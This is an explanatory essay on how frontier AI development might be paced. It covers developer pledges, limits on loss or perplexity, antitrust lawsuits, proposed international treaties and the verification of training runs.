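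Five developers could sign a promise to limit training that takes effect only once all five have signed. The first to sign risks nothing, because it can carry on as before until the others join. Similarly, the Council of Europe's AI convention binds no state until five have ratified it. If an outside evaluator catches one developer cheating, the other four may drop the limits too, so the cheater gains only a short head start. Such an agreement helps developers that would hold back if they trusted each other, but it doesn't restrain one that would rather race.

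OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a more generous conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, so the promise is very hard to enforce.

Conditional promises can also become an excuse. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards.

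### A limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities. It prefers to measure capability by *perplexity*, a metric of how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. Its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, as Raschka explains, and a lower number means better predictions. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

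The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on internal computer code that OpenAI kept out of training. When the loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Between those two points, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which means the typical probability the models gave the correct fragment of code rose from 37% to 47%. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany very large changes in ability, and nobody knows in advance which abilities the next small change will bring.

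Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they understand their models' behavior better and have better tools for monitoring it. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea. They would let the limits rise as safety methods improve, but require a developer to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

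On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he also raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

A limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable. Loss reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's level would hardly have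 restrained OpenAI before late 2025.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer could exclude the kind of text used in the test from pretraining and teach the same skills afterwards. Each company now scores itself on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. An independent body could give every developer the same secret test, though differences in how models divide text into fragments would still complicate the comparison.

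The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". But OpenAI's proposal allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity, so the objections are more a reason to add further limits than to give up on the idea.

One alternative is to limit how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define this work so that companies can't avoid the limit by relabeling it. They count doubtful cases as capability work because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than letting a company speed up AI under another name. The limit would cover reinforcement learning, but it would require audits of how each company uses its computers.

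Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that many people want to "pace" AI development but nobody knows what that means in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of figures begins to address that problem. The companies do not usually share such figures, because they show competitors where each company stands.

### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint slowdown in AI development can look like such an agreement. A customer who pays $20 a month would get a worse model for the same price than competition would have produced. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

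On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that most of the coordination took place on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to the companies doing so together, which they call a "shortcut".

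To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to take some action, which is harder than proving that their leaders endorsed an essay. A signed limit on perplexity would be much easier to challenge in court, because it would set a level of quality that no signatory could exceed. The features that make a safety agreement effective, such as a precise limit and a penalty for breaking it, also make it look more like a cartel agreement.

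In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers, "or at least enable" them, and to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions about safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed their request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request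 a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

In a post reproduced by The Code/X Archive, Amodei answers that Anthropic wants to slow only the very best models and leave companies that are catching up alone. Such a slowdown would narrow the leaders' advantage, so it would be an odd way to protect them from competition. But an exemption that let the leaders choose the terms could lead to a different agreement from the one he describes.

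Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But companies have little official advice to rely on, because the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the free-market group CEI complained. The Justice Department and the FTC were working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

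Guidance from the agencies would probably be enough for sharing incident reports, security methods and tests. It would help less with a joint limit on capability, because it doesn't prevent customers from suing, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. For a joint limit, developers would need an exemption from Congress or a limit set by the government. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the September plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation. The lack of a law therefore weakens voluntary commitments because even developers that want to hold back together could be sued for doing so.

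### Three designs for governments

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that the United States might pace its own developers before seeking an international agreement, partly because this would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy.

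Designs for an international agreement differ greatly in what they would demand.

| | Certification of countries | Treaty against premature superintelligence | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Each country makes its developers meet common minimum standards | No training above a fixed amount of computation; limits on dangerous research | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use |
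| Verification | An international body reviews each country's laws and regulators | Governments track AI chips and monitor how people use them | Independent checks, with no details yet |
| Sanction | Loss of trade in AI products and in the chips needed to make them | Export controls, economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the forbidden work | None announced |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes an international body that would certify countries instead of companies, much as international aviation bodies review how well each country oversees its airlines. American officials would still inspect American developers, so companies would not have to admit foreign inspectors. A country that failed its review could lose access to other members' markets and to AI chips. The main weakness is that a government might protect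 its own companies by inspecting them leniently, and the international body would have only indirect evidence of what those companies were doing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

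The upper limit on training is one hundredth of the number of operations at which the American state laws begin to apply. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, perhaps for decades, and concede that the political will for a halt does not yet exist.

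Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the third proposal on 30 November 2026. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The G20 is a useful place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members sign. A compact could still matter if governments wrote its terms into national law. Otherwise, it would resemble the pledges that companies have signed at past summits.

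### Where diplomacy stands

No international meeting in 2026 produced a binding rule for AI developers. The most inclusive was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 United Nations member states met in Geneva in July. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the written consultations, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

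The UN's 40-member scientific panel presented its first report at the same meeting and warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. But the co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the panel's work. This may protect the panel's credibility, but it leaves governments to decide how to respond to the evidence.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, invited the heads of several AI companies to its June summit in Évian, France. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and discussed sharing information about incidents. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's reporting system for AI developers, although their ministers had updated it the month before. On the last day of the summit, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition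 to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

The G20 text from September has even less to do with frontier safety. In the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), signatories promise to invest in training workers "on a voluntary basis". The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 also favors voluntary measures led by industry. Britain would therefore be asking G20 members for something quite different from what they have recently been willing to sign.

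The United States and China are building separate international groups. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for innovation. The American initiative, Pax Silica, has 24 signatories and deals mainly with supply chains for chips and minerals. Its declaration isn't binding, whereas the Chinese agreement may create duties between its members. Neither initiative appoints anyone to inspect frontier developers.

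The two governments have made a little more progress on safety through direct contact. In September, their presidents agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Sharing warnings is useful, especially after an accident, and requires much less trust than inspection, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

### Inspecting a training run

A limit on the computation used to train a model is easier to check than a limit on how dangerous the model can be, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate those chips through supply records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers, then move them into monitored facilities. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

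Inspectors might be able to check how a model was trained without seeing the developer's most valuable secrets. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that an inspector could compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the run. The developer could repeat a randomly chosen part of the training on its own premises, under supervision, to show that the account was true. The inspector would learn roughly how much computation the run used but would not take away a copy of the model.

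But even that information is sensitive. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research, even though METR is an American nonprofit that Anthropic chose. An inspector from a rival government would worry Anthropic much more. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

A stricter limit is also harder to enforce. If someone hid 100 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the chips would need almost 32 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, but only 116 days to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Enforcing the treaty would therefore require tracking quite small groups of chips, while enforcing a limit at the current frontier could focus on large data centers.

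Reinforcement learning is also hard to verify, because much of it consists of having a model attempt problems repeatedly, which can look like ordinary use. An inspector who only measured power or counted chips could miss it. Research on better algorithms leaves even fewer physical traces, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to police it. Verification looks feasible for very large training runs if governments cooperate, but is much less certain for the other ways of making AI more capable.

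### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

Neither the United States nor China seems ready to accept inspection. US federal policy rules out even a domestic licensing system, and Trump's adviser David Sacks opposes creating any regulator for AI. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that such an agency would create long queues and put American companies at a disadvantage, because China would not accept similar limits. A treaty covering both countries would address that disadvantage, but Sacks assumes that China would never agree to one, and Chinese officials may well assume the same about the United States.

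Governments that distrust each other can still agree to inspections. In 1987, after decades of hostility, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. The draft treaty for AI would similarly let the American and Chinese governments each do their own checking, so neither would have to trust a neutral agency. But missiles were easier to count than computations, and no company depended on selling them to millions of customers. It would be more realistic for the two governments to start by agreeing to report serious accidents to each other, and then to allow inspections of a few very large data centers.

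An agreement would also need a way to deal with countries that stayed out. Suppose a country gains 5 from having looser rules. It would join if staying out meant losing 8 because all its trading partners restricted trade with it. If partners that account for only half of that trade restricted it, the country would lose 4 and stay out. Trade sanctions therefore work best once most large economies have joined, and are least useful for getting an agreement started. Few other countries would stay out if both the United States and China were members, but the rest of the world would have trouble putting enough pressure on either of them if it refused to join.

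The draft treaty goes beyond trade by letting its members disrupt forbidden AI work in a country that never signed. Scher and colleagues think the danger of extinction justifies this. The targeted government might regard the disruption as an attack, so the treaty could start a serious conflict. Certification carries less of that risk, but a country willing to bear the economic cost could continue its AI work.

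### The case against strict global rules

Some critics fear that strict rules would concentrate power. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that companies could use safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty could help authoritarian governments, but think uncontrolled development is the greater threat to freedom.

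Their reply is more convincing about chips than about research. Governments can track a few thousand expensive machines without watching most of the population. Deciding which ideas scientists may study, and interviewing them to check that they comply, is much closer to the surveillance that Altman and colleagues feared. An agreement limited to large training runs would let developers use better algorithms to get around it, but it would give governments far less power over individuals.

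Strict rules would also delay benefits such as better medicines. Allowing people to use existing models reduces this loss but doesn't remove it, because people would still miss the benefits of models that nobody may train. A few months of extra testing would postpone the benefits slightly, while a halt lasting decades would deny them to many people alive today. The delay is easier to justify if extinction is a serious possibility, so people who disagree about the danger rarely agree about the treaty. Limits that rise as safety improves, like those OpenAI proposes, are partly a compromise between the two positions.

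Finally, governments could choose the wrong rule and find it hard to change. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would gradually permit more dangerous models as algorithms improve, or it could turn out to be needlessly low. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's members adjust the limit, and they want few governments to have a say so that changes can happen quickly. That makes errors easier to correct, but it also gives the United States and China more power over other countries. Requiring wider approval to loosen the limits than to tighten them would protect other countries from the riskier kind of change, but would make an overly strict limit harder to fix.
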